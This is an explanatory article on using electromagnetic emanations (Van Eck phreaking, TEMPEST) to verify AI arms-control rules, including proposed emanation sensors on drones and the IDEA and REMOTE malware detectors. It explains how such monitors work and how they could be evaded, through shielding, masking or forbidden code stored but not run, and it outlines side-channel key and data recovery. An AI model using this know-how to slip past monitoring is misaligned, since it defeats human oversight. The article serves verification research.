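# Van Eck phreaking as a way to verify AI arms control: feasibility and limits

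## What is Van Eck phreaking, and why might a treaty on AI use it?

Van Eck phreaking means recovering information from the radio-frequency energy that electronic equipment gives off unintentionally. Some of this energy varies with the equipment's activity, so someone with a suitable receiver can learn about a computer's work without touching the machine or connecting to its network. The technique is named after the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck, whose paper *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* (1985) showed that a television set could display the contents of a computer screen some distance away. "Phreaking" is older slang for tampering with telephone networks. Intelligence agencies had known about the effect since the Second World War. Arms control researchers took it up much later, because countries in a treaty restricting AI would need a way to check what each other's computers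 were doing, and radiation is one of the few physical signs that running software leaves.

### Wartime discovery and TEMPEST

An *emanation* is energy that a device leaks unintentionally and that varies with the device's activity. The US National Security Agency (NSA) described the problem in *TEMPEST*, a secret 1972 article that it later declassified in part. Schneier (2009), in *The Discovery of TEMPEST*, names Jeffrey Friedman as the author. According to the NSA article, the switches, contacts and relays of any machine that processes information electrically may emit radio energy or sound. The radio energy can travel half a mile (800 m) or more through open space. It can also enter nearby power lines, telephone lines or water pipes and travel along them for perhaps a mile.

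Bell Telephone's laboratory came across the effect by accident in 1943. A researcher was testing the 131-B2, a device that the US Army and Navy used to encipher teletypewriter messages, when he noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory spiked each time the machine advanced a step. On closer study, he found he could read the unenciphered message from the spikes. The Army's Signal Corps doubted that an enemy could exploit such a faint signal in the field and asked for proof. Bell's engineers moved into a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet (24 m) across the road from a Signal Corps cipher centre, and recorded for about an hour. Three or four hours later, they handed over about 75% of the text the centre had been processing.

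Bell proposed metal shielding against radiation, filters on the cables, and masking, which means burying the signal under other signals. It built a shielded and filtered version of the machine, but the Signal Corps rejected it because the enclosure trapped heat and made the controls hard to reach. Commanders instead received a warning and advice to control a zone about 100 feet (30 m) across around their communications centres. Little more happened until 1951, when the CIA read plain text from the same model a quarter of a mile (400 m) down its signal line. New rules required stations to control 200 feet (60 m) in every direction, run at least ten teletypewriters at once, or obtain a waiver. According to the NSA history, the 200-foot distance was arbitrary and was simply the most that most stations could reasonably maintain. Engineers then examined every other cipher machine and found that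 all of them radiated.

The NSA gave the problem the covername TEMPEST, which NATO also uses. The word now refers both to spying through emanations and to the standards that protect against it. Those standards matter to arms control because a state could hide its emanations from a treaty monitor with the same shields, filters and masking signals that armies developed to keep out spies.

### Van Eck's experiment

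Secrecy about TEMPEST led civilian engineers to think that only professionals with very sophisticated equipment could read emanations. Van Eck worked on radio interference at the laboratories of the Dutch post and telephone company PTT. In January 1983 he began a research project that proved them wrong, at least for computer displays.

Displays of that period drew their pictures as televisions did, by sweeping a beam of electrons across the glass line by line. The display's circuits amplified the signal that switched the beam on and off to several hundred volts. No other signal in the display rose far above the level of ordinary computer logic, and this one dominated the broadband radiation. The radiation resembled a television broadcast closely enough for a television set to show the picture. It lacked only the synchronisation pulses, which tell a set where each line and frame begins, so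 the picture drifted across the screen. Van Eck generated the pulses with an add-on circuit that cost about $15, and he judged that any electronics amateur could design and build one within a few days.

Van Eck used a simple dipole antenna and a normal television set on an open measuring site, and obtained a clear picture of a display's contents from about 50 m away. For displays in metal cases, the maximum distance was about 10 m. None of the displays exceeded the radio interference limits then under discussion, so complying with those limits would not have prevented eavesdropping.

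Van Eck also estimated much longer ranges, about 1 km for a display in a plastic case and 200 m for one in a metal case, and later retellings often present ranges of this order as measured results. He reasoned that a directional antenna would add at least 10 decibels (dB), a tenfold gain in power, that nearby reflecting objects might add 3 dB, and that the displays radiated most strongly at frequencies between the television bands, which his set could not receive. In open space, a range twenty times longer needs 400 times the power, or 26 dB. The antenna and reflections supply 13 dB, so the stronger frequencies would have to supply the other 13 dB. This is plausible, since he measured resonances up to 15 dB above neighbouring frequencies in one display, but he described no test with a measured range of 1 km.

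Van Eck's group took the equipment to the car park of a building where someone was using a word processor. From a car, they displayed the text on their own television screen and photographed it, and the photographs convinced the sceptics in his organisation. In February 1985 the group repeated the exercise in London with the BBC, using a van with a 10 m mast, a more directional antenna and an amplifier. The paper describes the distance only as "large" and does not disclose what the van picked up. Many people watched the team work in broad daylight, and nobody asked what they were doing. Van Eck also found that any one terminal could be picked out from a roomful, because even two units of the same type radiated most strongly at different frequencies.

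Van Eck had two advantages that someone eavesdropping on an AI processor's calculations would not have. The signal he wanted was the strongest broadband signal in the display, and it encoded a picture in an order that every television set already followed.

The name has spread from screens to computers in general, and arms control writers use it in this wide sense. In *AI Verification* (2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Matthew Mittelsteadt uses "Van Eck radiation" for the electromagnetic radiation that computers and unshielded electronic devices emit when they process code. The phenomenon was never limited to screens, as the NSA's list of affected equipment, from intercoms to computers, makes clear. Mittelsteadt cites the NSA article for the claim that an interceptor can work out a system's functions and even its code, but the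 article's published cases concern the text passing through cipher machines and teletypewriters, which is much easier to recover than a program.

### Verification, and why AI resists it

In arms control, verification means collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is keeping its obligations. This differs from verification in computer science, which means showing that software behaves as its designers intended. A monitor can be useful without being infallible. Mittelsteadt uses the standard of Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who wanted verification to reveal a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit. A monitor that falls short of this standard may still deter a government that cannot be sure its violations will go unnoticed.

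States can gather the information in two broad ways. One is through *national technical means*, which are a state's own satellites, antennas and other remote sensors, used without the other side's help. The other is through cooperation, such as when a state admits inspectors or accepts instruments on its territory. Treaties can combine remote sensing with inspection. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would authorise on-site inspections to investigate events detected by remote sensor stations, although the treaty is not on track to enter into force. For AI, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) draws on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose safeguards check that nuclear technology is not used for military purposes.

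Much of this experience concerns things that are large, loud or radioactive. AI is software, and an inspector cannot tell from the outside of a drone whether a person or a program decides when it fires. Mittelsteadt adds that the code is often too complex for an inspector to follow, especially when machine learning has written or adjusted it, and that governments and companies guard their algorithms closely. An inspector who sees only part of a system cannot rule out a hidden program in the rest, but a military is very unlikely to show the whole system.

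The same chips and models also serve civilian and military purposes, which War on the Rocks argues makes cheating harder to detect and states less willing to disclose what they have. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* proposes that the parties first agree on which code, training data, logs and model *weights* to share. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. Privacy protections would ensure that no state had to hand over everything. The precedents are discouraging. The Biological Weapons Convention has gone decades without a working verification regime, and New START, which capped the deployed strategic warheads of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026.

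Emanations appeal to some arms control writers because they might ease two problems with verifying limits on AI, which are that programs can't be seen from outside and that their owners want to keep them secret. Running a program drives currents through a chip, and these currents emit electromagnetic radiation. A receiver that picks up this radiation may detect that something has happened on the chip without anyone reading the code.

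### The rules a monitor might check

How much inspectors must learn depends on what the treaty forbids. Mittelsteadt has in mind a ban on AI control of certain weapon functions, chiefly the decision to use force. Inspectors would have to verify that a human gives the commands to fire, and later that nobody has altered the system since their visit.

Other proposals concern data centres. In *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that works on the risks of advanced AI, lists claims that a monitor might confirm by tapping network cables. The list includes two rules that recur in discussions of AI treaties, that the facility carries out no unreported training run (the long computation that produces a model's weights) and that it uses only approved models. It also includes rules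 about what people use an approved model for, and a check that safety tests examine the declared model rather than a decoy. These are harder to confirm with any sensor that registers only chip activity, because the same model may run in much the same way for a permitted and a forbidden purpose.

*When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, sketches a regime in which laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters keep tamper-evident records of chip use. A joint secretariat compares reports from these records with chip inventories and "other monitoring", and can request access when the evidence suggests a breach. Emanation sensors would count as "other monitoring", used alongside the records and inventories.

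No such regime exists between the US and China, the two leading AI powers. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the two countries had agreed to talks, but War on the Rocks points out that the dialogue has no verification mechanism. Two months later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, which is close to the rule Mittelsteadt had in mind. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how it would work.

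### Three uses of the same radiation

An inspector could use emanations in three ways, and success at one is weak evidence for the others.

*Covert listening from outside* is the traditional use. The listener places a receiver beyond the fence, without the help of the machine's owner and ideally without the owner's knowledge. Bell's engineers did this on Varick Street, and van Eck did it from a car park. Someone may have tried it in Japan in 1962, when an American officer noticed a concealed antenna at a government hospital perhaps 100 feet (30 m) from his cipher centre. The antenna was gone by the next day. A state that checked a treaty this way would be relying on national technical means. It would not need anyone's permission, but it would have to contend with distance, walls and any shielding the other side installed.

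*A consented sensor* works under opposite conditions. The host state, whose machines are under inspection, lets the inspector attach a receiver to a machine that has already passed inspection. The sensor records the radiation patterns of the approved software as a baseline and signals when later patterns differ. Mittelsteadt proposed this arrangement for drones and other military systems. The sensor only has to detect that something has changed, so an alarm would not identify the change. If the original inspection had missed a forbidden program, the absence of an alarm would be weak evidence of compliance.

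*Reading a model's contents* means trying to recover a neural network's structure or weights from the radiation of the chip that runs it, which requires far more information from the signal. Few treaty rules require this, and a host state would regard it as theft of what it most wants to protect. Laboratory success would confirm that emanations carry detailed information, but it would also give host states a reason to refuse any receiver near their machines.

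What a monitor must detect depends on the rule. If inspectors have already confirmed that AI does not control a drone, detecting change could be enough. To find an undeclared training run, a monitor must classify the workload (the job the chips are running) at least coarsely, so that it can distinguish training from other heavy computing. A rule that permits only approved models is harder to verify, because the monitor must tell apart models that may run on identical chips, preferably without learning their weights.

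## How does a computer's radiation carry information about its work?

A computer's radiation carries information because the currents that produce it depend on what the computer is doing. Engineers use the term *side channel* for any physical effect of computing, such as radiation, power use or timing, that reveals something about the computation. How much an observer can learn from the radiation depends on how strongly the computer's activity changes it, how close the receiver is, how much noise the receiver picks up and how often the computer repeats the same work.

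### From transistors to fields

A processor represents each bit, a 0 or a 1, as a low or high voltage on a wire. Transistors change the bit by letting charge flow onto the wire or drain from it. According to Agrawal, Archambeault and colleagues, in *The EM Side–Channel(s)* (2002), current in CMOS circuits, the standard technology for digital chips, ideally flows only during these changes. A clock, a voltage that alternates between high and low at a steady rate, controls when the changes happen. The chip therefore draws current in bursts timed by the clock, and the size of each burst depends partly on how many bits change. Replacing the byte 00000000 with 11111111 changes eight bits, while replacing it with 00000001 changes only one.

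These bursts also pass through the chip's power rails, its package and the circuit board that supplies it. A current produces a magnetic field around its conductor, and a voltage produces an electric field. When the current and voltage change, so do the fields, and some of the energy leaves as a radio wave. Kuhn's *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* (2006) describes how ordinary wiring becomes an unintentional antenna. Each time a current switches on or off in a conductor, the conductor emits a brief impulse with energy spread over a wide range of frequencies. If the impulse lasts a billionth of a second, most of its energy lies between zero and 1 gigahertz (GHz, a billion cycles per second).

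Each part of a computer emits its own radiation and also disturbs the radiation of nearby parts. Agrawal and colleagues therefore consider radiation a richer source of information than power consumption. A meter on the power supply measures only the total current, while a radio receiver can pick up several signals that reflect different parts of the machine.

An antenna or a small probe turns the fields back into a voltage, which an amplifier strengthens and a digitiser converts into a list of numbers. The list recorded during one run of a computation is called a *trace*. Digitising can destroy information because a digitiser has a limited number of levels. An 8-bit digitiser has 256, so if a strong clock signal fills that range, rounding may erase a much weaker signal alongside it.

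### How activity modulates a clock signal

Monitors can avoid some of this loss by looking for the information in a different part of the radio spectrum. A computer contains many strong, regular signals, such as its clocks, and the computer's activity can make them slightly stronger or weaker. Radio engineers call this amplitude modulation, and AM stations use it deliberately to transmit sound. The regular signal is the carrier. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, a study of emanations from graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that run most AI models), write the received signal as

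s(t) = A(t)cos(2πft + φ)

Here t is time, f is the carrier's frequency and φ is its phase, or the point in the cycle at which the wave starts. The information about the computation is in A(t), the wave's changing height, and not in the cosine, which describes the regular wave.

Suppose a program alternates between heavy and light work at a frequency g, so that A(t) = A₀[1 + m cos(2πgt)], where A₀ is the average height and m is the fraction by which it varies. Multiplying this by the carrier produces the original wave at f and two weaker waves, called sidebands, at f + g and f − g. Their distance from the carrier shows how often the work repeats, and their strength shows how much the work affects the carrier.

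A receiver can recover A(t) by multiplying the signal by 2cos(2πft + φ), a wave that matches the carrier. The result is A(t) plus a copy that oscillates at twice the carrier frequency, and a filter removes the copy. Horvath and colleagues tuned their receiver to the GPU's clock frequency of 2,565 megahertz (MHz) and kept only a 2 MHz band around it. This let them use a software-defined radio instead of an expensive oscilloscope that can record every frequency up to the clock's.

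Agrawal and colleagues showed how much modulation can help in an experiment on a smart card, a payment-style card with a small processor. They programmed the card to repeat a loop of 13 clock cycles, which at a clock speed of 3.68 MHz ran about 283,000 times a second. A probe at the back of the card recorded about 284 repetitions. The loop was invisible to the eye in the direct recording, and a plot of the recording's frequencies showed it only on a logarithmic scale. With the probe in the same place, they then tuned a receiver to 150.88 MHz, a multiple of the clock frequency, and the loop stood out clearly after the same number of repetitions. Because a clock wave has sharp edges, it contains many multiples of its basic frequency, called harmonics, and each can serve as a carrier in a quieter part of the spectrum.

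The carriers that respond to a program's activity vary from machine to machine. In *FASE*, Callan, Zajić and Prvulovic (2015) developed a way to find them. They ran a test program that alternated between two activities, such as reading from main memory and reading from the processor's own fast memory, about 43,300 times a second. They then repeated the measurement at slightly different rates. If a signal's sidebands shifted by the same amount as the rate, the program was modulating that signal. Radio stations' sidebands did not shift with the rate, so the method worked without shielding in a city with hundreds of stations nearby.

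The strongest signals that varied with the computer's activity came from three sources. Voltage regulators, which supply the chips with power, switch on and off at roughly 200 to 500 kilohertz (kHz), and their signals varied with the power that the processor or memory drew. Signals from the memory's clock and from the periodic refreshing of memory varied with memory use. But the processor clocks in the computers that Callan and colleagues tested gave off only weak signals, which did not measurably vary with processor activity.

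Horvath and colleagues found information about a model at the clock frequency of their GPU's core, although the memory clock radiated much more strongly. The equation therefore describes the form of the signal, but a monitor can't use it to choose a carrier without measuring each type of machine. The choice affects what the monitor learns, because a regulator's signal mostly reflects power use and a memory clock's signal reflects memory traffic.

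### Near field and far field

Close to the source, in the *near field*, much of the energy moves back and forth between the conductor and the fields around it without escaping. Further out, in the *far field*, the energy travels away as a wave. Very close to a small source, field strength can fall with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance divides it by eight. In the far field, doubling the distance only halves it.

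The near field also contains more local detail. A probe a few millimetres wide, held above one part of a chip, picks up that part much more strongly than its neighbours, while a distant antenna receives the signals from the whole machine together. Agrawal and colleagues got their best recordings with probes placed as close to the device as possible, although they also received some modulated carriers with ordinary antennas from much further away.

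There is no sharp boundary between the two regions, but engineers often estimate it with the formula

R = 2D²/λ

where D is the largest dimension of the radiating object and λ is the wavelength. Horvath and colleagues applied it to their GPU. A 2,565 MHz wave is about 12 cm long, and they took the radiating object to be the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, which is 2.5 cm across. This gives R = 2 × (0.025 m)²/0.12 m, or about 1 cm. They placed their antennas 25 cm and 100 cm from the die, so by this estimate both were well into the far field.

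According to the paper, the die may not be the part that radiates. If a 30 cm length of circuit board or cable radiated instead, the same formula would put the start of the far field at 1.5 m, and both antennas would be closer than that. The formula is also meant for sources at least about half a wavelength long, and the die is shorter. For sources much smaller than a wavelength, a common rule puts the edge of the innermost region, where stored energy dominates, at λ/2π. For this GPU that is about 2 cm, and waves dominate fully only after one or two wavelengths, or 12 to 24 cm. The "far field" label is therefore less certain than the calculation suggests, but this doesn't change the main observation that an antenna a metre away received a signal that depended on the model.

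How quickly the signal fades with distance depends heavily on the carrier's frequency. A voltage regulator that switches at 300 kHz produces waves a kilometre long, so its near field, where the signal can fade steeply, extends about 160 m (λ/2π). A receiver anywhere in the same building would be within that range. The large currents that regulators switch partly offset this fading, and long power cables can carry the signals further.

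### Signal, noise and the Shannon-Hartley limit

Whether a monitor can use a signal depends on how strong the signal is compared with everything else the receiver picks up. The *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR) is the power of the wanted signal divided by the power of the noise. Noise includes random electrical fluctuations in the receiver and emissions from radio stations, other computers and other programs running on the same chip as the one being monitored.

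Engineers usually give the ratio in decibels, calculated as 10 log₁₀(SNR). A ratio of 1 is 0 dB, 10 is 10 dB and 1,000 is 30 dB. A negative figure means the noise is stronger than the signal, so at −20 dB the noise has a hundred times the signal's power. *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations* (Kuhn, 2005) puts the minimum ratio for a person to read intercepted screen text at about 10 dB.

The Shannon-Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which a channel can carry information without errors:

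C = B log₂(1 + SNR)

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the bandwidth (the width of the band of frequencies that the receiver accepts), and SNR is the plain ratio, not the figure in decibels. With the 2 MHz bandwidth that Horvath and colleagues used, an SNR of 20 dB would allow at most 13.3 million bits per second, and 0 dB would allow 2 million. At −30 dB, where the signal is far weaker than the noise, it could still carry up to about 2,900 bits per second.

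Bandwidth also limits the detail a receiver can resolve. A receiver 2 MHz wide can separate events about half a microsecond apart, and a 2,565 MHz clock completes nearly 1,300 cycles in that time. To observe individual cycles, the receiver would need a bandwidth comparable to the clock frequency. It would then pick up more noise, and probably also signals from powerful transmitters such as mobile phone masts.

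The theorem gives an upper limit, and leaking computers fall well short of it. The formula assumes simple random noise and a sender who encodes the message as efficiently as possible. A computer does not encode its activity to help the monitor, and much of what it leaks is irrelevant to the monitor. The limit is more useful for showing what is impossible, and MIRI uses it to calculate how thoroughly inspectors would have to suppress secret radio transmissions from a data centre. To hold a 1 GHz channel to 1,000 bits per second, they would need to keep the hidden signal about 62 dB below the noise.

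### Why displays are easy targets

Van Eck could read a screen with a television set partly because a display's signal repeats. The computer sends the whole picture to the screen 60 to 85 times a second, and the picture often stays the same for seconds or minutes. An eavesdropper can record many copies, line them up and add them together.

This works because the picture is the same in every copy and the noise is not. If the eavesdropper adds N copies, the signal's voltage grows N times, and since power depends on the square of the voltage, the signal's power grows N² times. Random noise partly cancels itself, so its power grows only N times. The SNR therefore improves by a factor of N, which in decibels is

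gain = 10 log₁₀(N)

A display that refreshes 60 times a second sends 600 frames in ten seconds, and averaging them raises the signal by about 28 dB relative to the noise. A signal that starts 18 dB below the noise would then be about 10 dB above it, which is enough to read text. Kuhn averaged only 12 frames, which took 160 milliseconds and gained about 11 dB, and read text from a laptop 10 m away, through three plasterboard walls, in a building with more than a hundred other computers.

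The copies must line up precisely to be averaged. According to Kuhn's formula, averaging 600 frames of a million pixels each requires the eavesdropper to know the refresh rate to within about one part in a billion. The display's timing drifts, which limits a manually tuned receiver to fewer than 1,000 frames. Software can find the exact rate afterwards from a recording. The need for precision also helps the eavesdropper pick out one display among many. Two identical monitors run at slightly different rates, so when the receiver matches one, the other's picture drifts and averages into a blur.

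Text is also easier to recover because letters have familiar shapes, which a reader can recognise even when parts are missing, and because most of their detail is in sharp vertical edges, which produce strong impulses. The eavesdropper also needs to find only a few settings, such as the line and frame rates, to turn the signal back into a picture.

### Why processors are harder

A processor's work seldom repeats so regularly. Callan and colleagues point out that even a simple loop does not always take the same time, because programs share parts of the machine and can delay one another. Many computers also deliberately vary their clock frequencies slightly to spread out interference, which blurs the carrier and its sidebands. When a monitor averages many runs of a program, the same step may occur at a different moment in each.

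Small timing errors can greatly weaken the measured signal. Horvath and colleagues could not be sure that a given calculation on their small GPU would fall in the same clock cycle every time, and they got better results by smoothing each trace over three to five cycles. If a burst were equally likely to fall in any of five cycles, averaging the traces would reduce its peak to one fifth of its height, a loss of 14 dB. Adding the five cycles together gathers the scattered signal but also adds their noise, so it recovers only about half of the 14 dB.

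Processors also do many things at once. GPUs group their calculations into sets of 32 or 64 that run together, and a large chip runs many sets at the same time, so their radiation overlaps. On a general-purpose computer, the operating system and other programs add their own activity.

*Injected and Leaked* (2026) attributes the shrinking range of eavesdropping to low-voltage electronics and better shielding. It concludes that the risk remains notable mostly for high-voltage digital transmissions, such as display images and keystrokes sent over USB cables.

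AI models repeat much of their work, since a chip uses the same weights each time it processes a new piece of text. But a monitor gains the full benefit of averaging only if the input is also the same, or if the monitor knows how it differs. Horvath and colleagues supplied the inputs themselves and averaged 500 traces of each, for a gain of 27 dB. Inspectors could do the same if the host state agreed to run a test program repeatedly, but a covert listener would have to record whatever the machine was doing. Kuhn thought other emanations were unlikely to offer a much higher gain than video, except perhaps when malicious software deliberately broadcasts a signal.

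### Four depths of information

Someone monitoring a computer's radiation can try to learn, from easiest to hardest, whether the machine is active, what kind of program it is running, which instructions it is executing and which data values it is processing.

Activity is the easiest thing to detect because it changes the machine's total power use. A busy processor draws more current than an idle one, and its voltage regulator radiates more strongly. If the processor stays busy for minutes or hours, the monitor can observe a narrow frequency band for that long, which keeps out most of the noise. Detecting activity could contradict a claim that a cluster of chips was switched off, but it would not show whether an active cluster's work was permitted.

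A monitor can use the timing of a program's loops to identify what kind of program it is. Programs spend much of their time in loops, and each loop adds sidebands at its own rate, as the 13-cycle loop did on the smart card. The monitor can compare these patterns with recordings of known programs, though two programs with similar loops may be hard to tell apart. According to *Application Inference using Machine Learning based Side Channel Analysis* (2019), researchers had already used emanations to recognise the kind of program on a device and to detect malicious code, but existing methods required physical access to the device or a position close to it. A monitor looking for an undeclared training run would need to know what kind of program is running.

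Individual instructions last a few billionths of a second or less, and a modern processor works on several at a time. Recording their radiation directly on a fast processor could require more than 10 billion samples a second. Researchers often avoid this by writing a test program that alternates two instructions at a fixed rate, so that any difference in their radiation appears as a steady tone. This shows that the two instructions radiate differently, but someone monitoring a computer cannot expect an ordinary program to alternate them at a fixed rate.

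Data values are usually the hardest to recover, because an instruction radiates almost identically whatever number it handles. Agrawal and colleagues detected the difference on a smart card that ran DES, an old encryption standard. They recorded the card's radiation during 2,000 encryptions of random inputs and sorted the recordings into two groups by the value of one bit in the calculation. They then averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result was close to zero at most moments, but it rose when the card used the bit and leaked its value. An attacker can guess part of a secret key, calculate what the bit would have been in each encryption if the guess were right, and check whether the same rise appears.

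Data can sometimes be easier to read than this order suggests. On another smart card, one bit of a byte slowed the clock slightly, so the bit could be read from the signal's frequency. In some forms of the RSA encryption method, the processor performs an extra multiplication only when a bit of the secret key is 1, so a monitor who can recognise the operations can read the key. This second shortcut seldom works on neural networks, because a chip normally carries out the same multiplications whatever the weights are. Anyone trying to recover the weights must instead detect the small differences in the signal that different numbers produce.

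## Can a sensor on an inspected machine show that its software has changed?

A sensor can detect software changes on small circuit boards that run one known program. Engineers have used radio receivers to detect the addition of a few lines of code, usually with few false alarms. But these boards are much simpler than an AI server or the main computer of a military drone. An alarm also shows only that a machine's radiation has changed, which doesn't prove that its owner has broken a treaty.

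### Mittelsteadt's proposal

An inspection shows what software a machine contains on the day of the visit. The owner could change it as soon as the inspectors leave, so Mittelsteadt looked for ways to keep checking. His main example is a military drone that must not use force without a human decision.

The inspectors first check whether the drone complies, which doesn't require access to all of it. The owner opens the weapons-release system, and the inspectors trace the source of every command it can receive. The drone passes if they can trace all firing commands to a human. They assume that AI may control any part they cannot examine, such as the operating system, so they cannot confirm compliance if a firing command could come from such a part.

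With the owner's consent, the inspectors then attach an *emanation sensor* to the drone, inside any shielding. Its recordings of the approved software form the *baseline profile*, which Mittelsteadt describes as a dictionary of expected patterns. If a later pattern is not in the dictionary, the sensor alerts the inspectors. The cause might be malware, a redesign by the owner or something harmless. The inspectors return, look for the cause and decide whether the drone still complies.

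Mittelsteadt also proposes a more exact tool, the cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a program's code. The hash changes completely if even one character of the code changes, so inspectors could record the hash of the approved software and compare it with one calculated later. However, a device has to read all the code to calculate the hash, and Mittelsteadt concedes that a permanently installed device would be somewhat invasive. An emanation sensor needs no access to the code. It also responds to what the processor is running, whereas a hash covers only the stored files chosen for hashing.

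Code affects a machine's radiation only when it runs, so the sensor can't detect a program that is only stored. If the owner stored a forbidden firing program on the drone and first ran it in wartime, the radiation would match the baseline until then. The alarm might come too late to meet Nitze's standard, which requires detection early enough for the other side to respond.

### Why bluntness could be an advantage

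Mittelsteadt accepts that inspectors would learn little from radiation about what a complex machine is doing. Computers run several programs at once, so any instructions recovered would be mixed together. They would also be in machine code, the numerical commands a processor carries out, which varies between types of processor. He concludes that someone monitoring a drone's radiation probably could not work out which algorithms it was running, and could not prove whether it contained AI or whether AI controlled a particular function.

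A sensor therefore could not replace the first inspection. Mittelsteadt argues that this lack of detail makes it more suitable for later checks. Once inspectors have approved the software, they only need to know whether it has changed, which the sensor can detect without exposing the design. A government that would never let a foreign inspector read its drone's code might accept a device that reports only a match or a mismatch.

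The argument is strongest if the sensor sends out only the alarm. The raw recordings contain more information, because a receiver that can detect small changes in a program must record the program's activity in some detail. The designers would have to limit what the sensor could disclose, for example by having it delete its recordings after each comparison.

Mittelsteadt calls the sensor "theoretical", and CSET's summary of his report states that researchers still need to assess whether the proposed tools are technically viable and practical to operate. He nevertheless considers the method scientifically grounded, citing a study funded by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. According to Mittelsteadt, the process used in the study detected malware more than 99% of the time and could detect treaty violations "with certainty beyond a reasonable doubt".

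### How the cited detector works

*IDEA* (Khan, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues, 2019, *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing*) describes this detector, which was designed to protect medical devices, industrial controllers and other critical equipment from malware. It closely resembles the sensor that Mittelsteadt proposes.

The detector tunes to the processor's clock frequency and measures how the strength of the clock signal changes, as an AM radio does. During training, it cuts the signal from an approved program into short, overlapping pieces called words. On the main test board, each word lasts 5 microseconds, or about 250 clock cycles. The detector subtracts each word's average and rescales the word so that differences in overall signal strength don't affect matching. It stores the words in a dictionary, merging similar ones to keep it small.

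During monitoring, the detector cuts the new signal into pieces of the same length and replaces each one with the most similar word in the dictionary. This produces a reconstruction of the signal made entirely of approved patterns. If x(n) is the received signal at sample n and y(n) is the reconstruction, the error is

e(n) = (x(n) − y(n))²

The detector averages this error over a period, normally 256 samples or 40 microseconds, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. Because the dictionary contains the approved software's patterns, that software should produce a smaller error than unfamiliar software. Averaging keeps brief mismatches from setting off alarms, but it also makes very short intrusions harder to detect.

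The method's accuracy depends heavily on the length of the words. When Khan and colleagues used words of 16 samples, the dictionary could reproduce almost any signal, including those from unfamiliar programs. With 128 samples, even approved programs matched poorly, because small delays inside the processor made each run slightly different. Words of 32 to 64 samples separated approved from unfamiliar software well. A treaty sensor would need similar adjustment for each type of machine, and the inspectors and the host state would have to agree on it.

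### What the tests found

Khan and colleagues ran their main tests on a development board with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, set up as a simple processor. They placed an antenna 1 to 3 m away and ran three small programs that researchers often use to test software analysis tools. In some runs they added malware that sent a burst of network traffic or encrypted 16 bytes of data, the way ransomware encrypts a victim's files. In others they changed the program itself. One change stopped a text-search program from reporting words that began with certain letters. A change like this could sabotage a tool for searching intercepted messages.

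Most results are reported as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen altered run a higher error score than a randomly chosen clean run. A perfect detector scores 100%, and guessing scores 50%. The share of attacks a detector catches depends on how many false alarms the operator will tolerate when setting the threshold, so an AUC of 99% doesn't mean that the detector catches 99% of attacks.

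The AUC for the network attack and the ransomware was above 99.5% in all three programs. Changes to a program's own code were harder to detect. Catching all of them would mean false alarms in up to 1% of clean runs for two of the programs and up to 12% for the third. These changes are the closest match to what a treaty monitor would look for, but only 22 of the 424 altered runs contained them.

According to the abstract, the AUC is above 99.5%, and detection is 100% with fewer than 1% false alarms, at distances up to 3 m. Either figure could be the source of Mittelsteadt's "more than 99 percent", but he doesn't mention the false alarms. The abstract doesn't include the weaker results, including the 12% figure and AUCs of about 98% for two of the programs at 3 m.

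Khan and colleagues then tested three working devices built around the Arduino Uno, a cheap board with a 16 MHz processor: a medical syringe pump, a temperature controller for a soldering iron and a robotic arm. This time they used a magnetic probe near the board. One attack added just two lines to the soldering iron's program, making it set the wrong temperature under certain conditions. The detector caught every attack on all three devices and raised no false alarms.

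This result is encouraging because a forbidden change to a drone could be just as small. But the researchers tested each device with only 25 clean runs. A detector that raised a false alarm in one out of nine clean runs on average would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in 25.

They also inserted fragments of another program's signal into an approved recording to find the shortest intrusion they could reliably detect. It was about 200 instructions on the FPGA board and about 800 on a small Linux computer, because the operating system's activity made even approved runs vary.

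### Making the detector robust

*REMOTE* (Sehatbakhsh, Nazari and colleagues, 2019) describes a second detector, which members of the same research group developed to handle conditions outside the laboratory. Its radio receiver cost less than $30, and the hardware for close-range measurements cost about $35 in all, excluding the computer that analysed the signals. The detector identifies sections of a program by their loops, which produce peaks (sidebands) on either side of the clock frequency. Extra instructions make each pass through a loop longer and move its peaks closer to the clock frequency. On a Linux board with a 1 GHz processor, adding a few malicious lines to the main loop of a soldering-iron program moved a peak by 94 kHz, which corresponds to a loop about 4% slower.

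The detector also learns the order in which the sections of a program normally run. In one test, an attacker made the syringe pump skip the step that checks whether a command is genuine and go straight to moving the syringe. The code that moved the syringe was approved, but it ran at the wrong time, and the detector raised an alarm. A drone sensor could similarly check that the step for human approval of a strike always runs before the step that releases the weapon.

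In the largest test of the syringe pump, the detector caught all 1,000 attacks and raised false alarms in 0.3% of 1,000 clean runs. For an altered robotic arm, it caught more than 98.2% of attacks, with false alarms in fewer than 0.2% of clean runs. Khan, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues (2019) also built a neural-network version and reported 100% accuracy for a syringe-pump attack on two small computers.

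### Do small boards resemble drones or AI servers?

The test boards resemble some parts of a drone. The controller for a drone's motor or weapons rack may be a simple processor that repeats a few tasks at a fixed clock speed, like the Arduino in the tested robotic arm. The detector worked even though the arm's motors were close to the processor, because motors emit signals at much lower frequencies than the clock.

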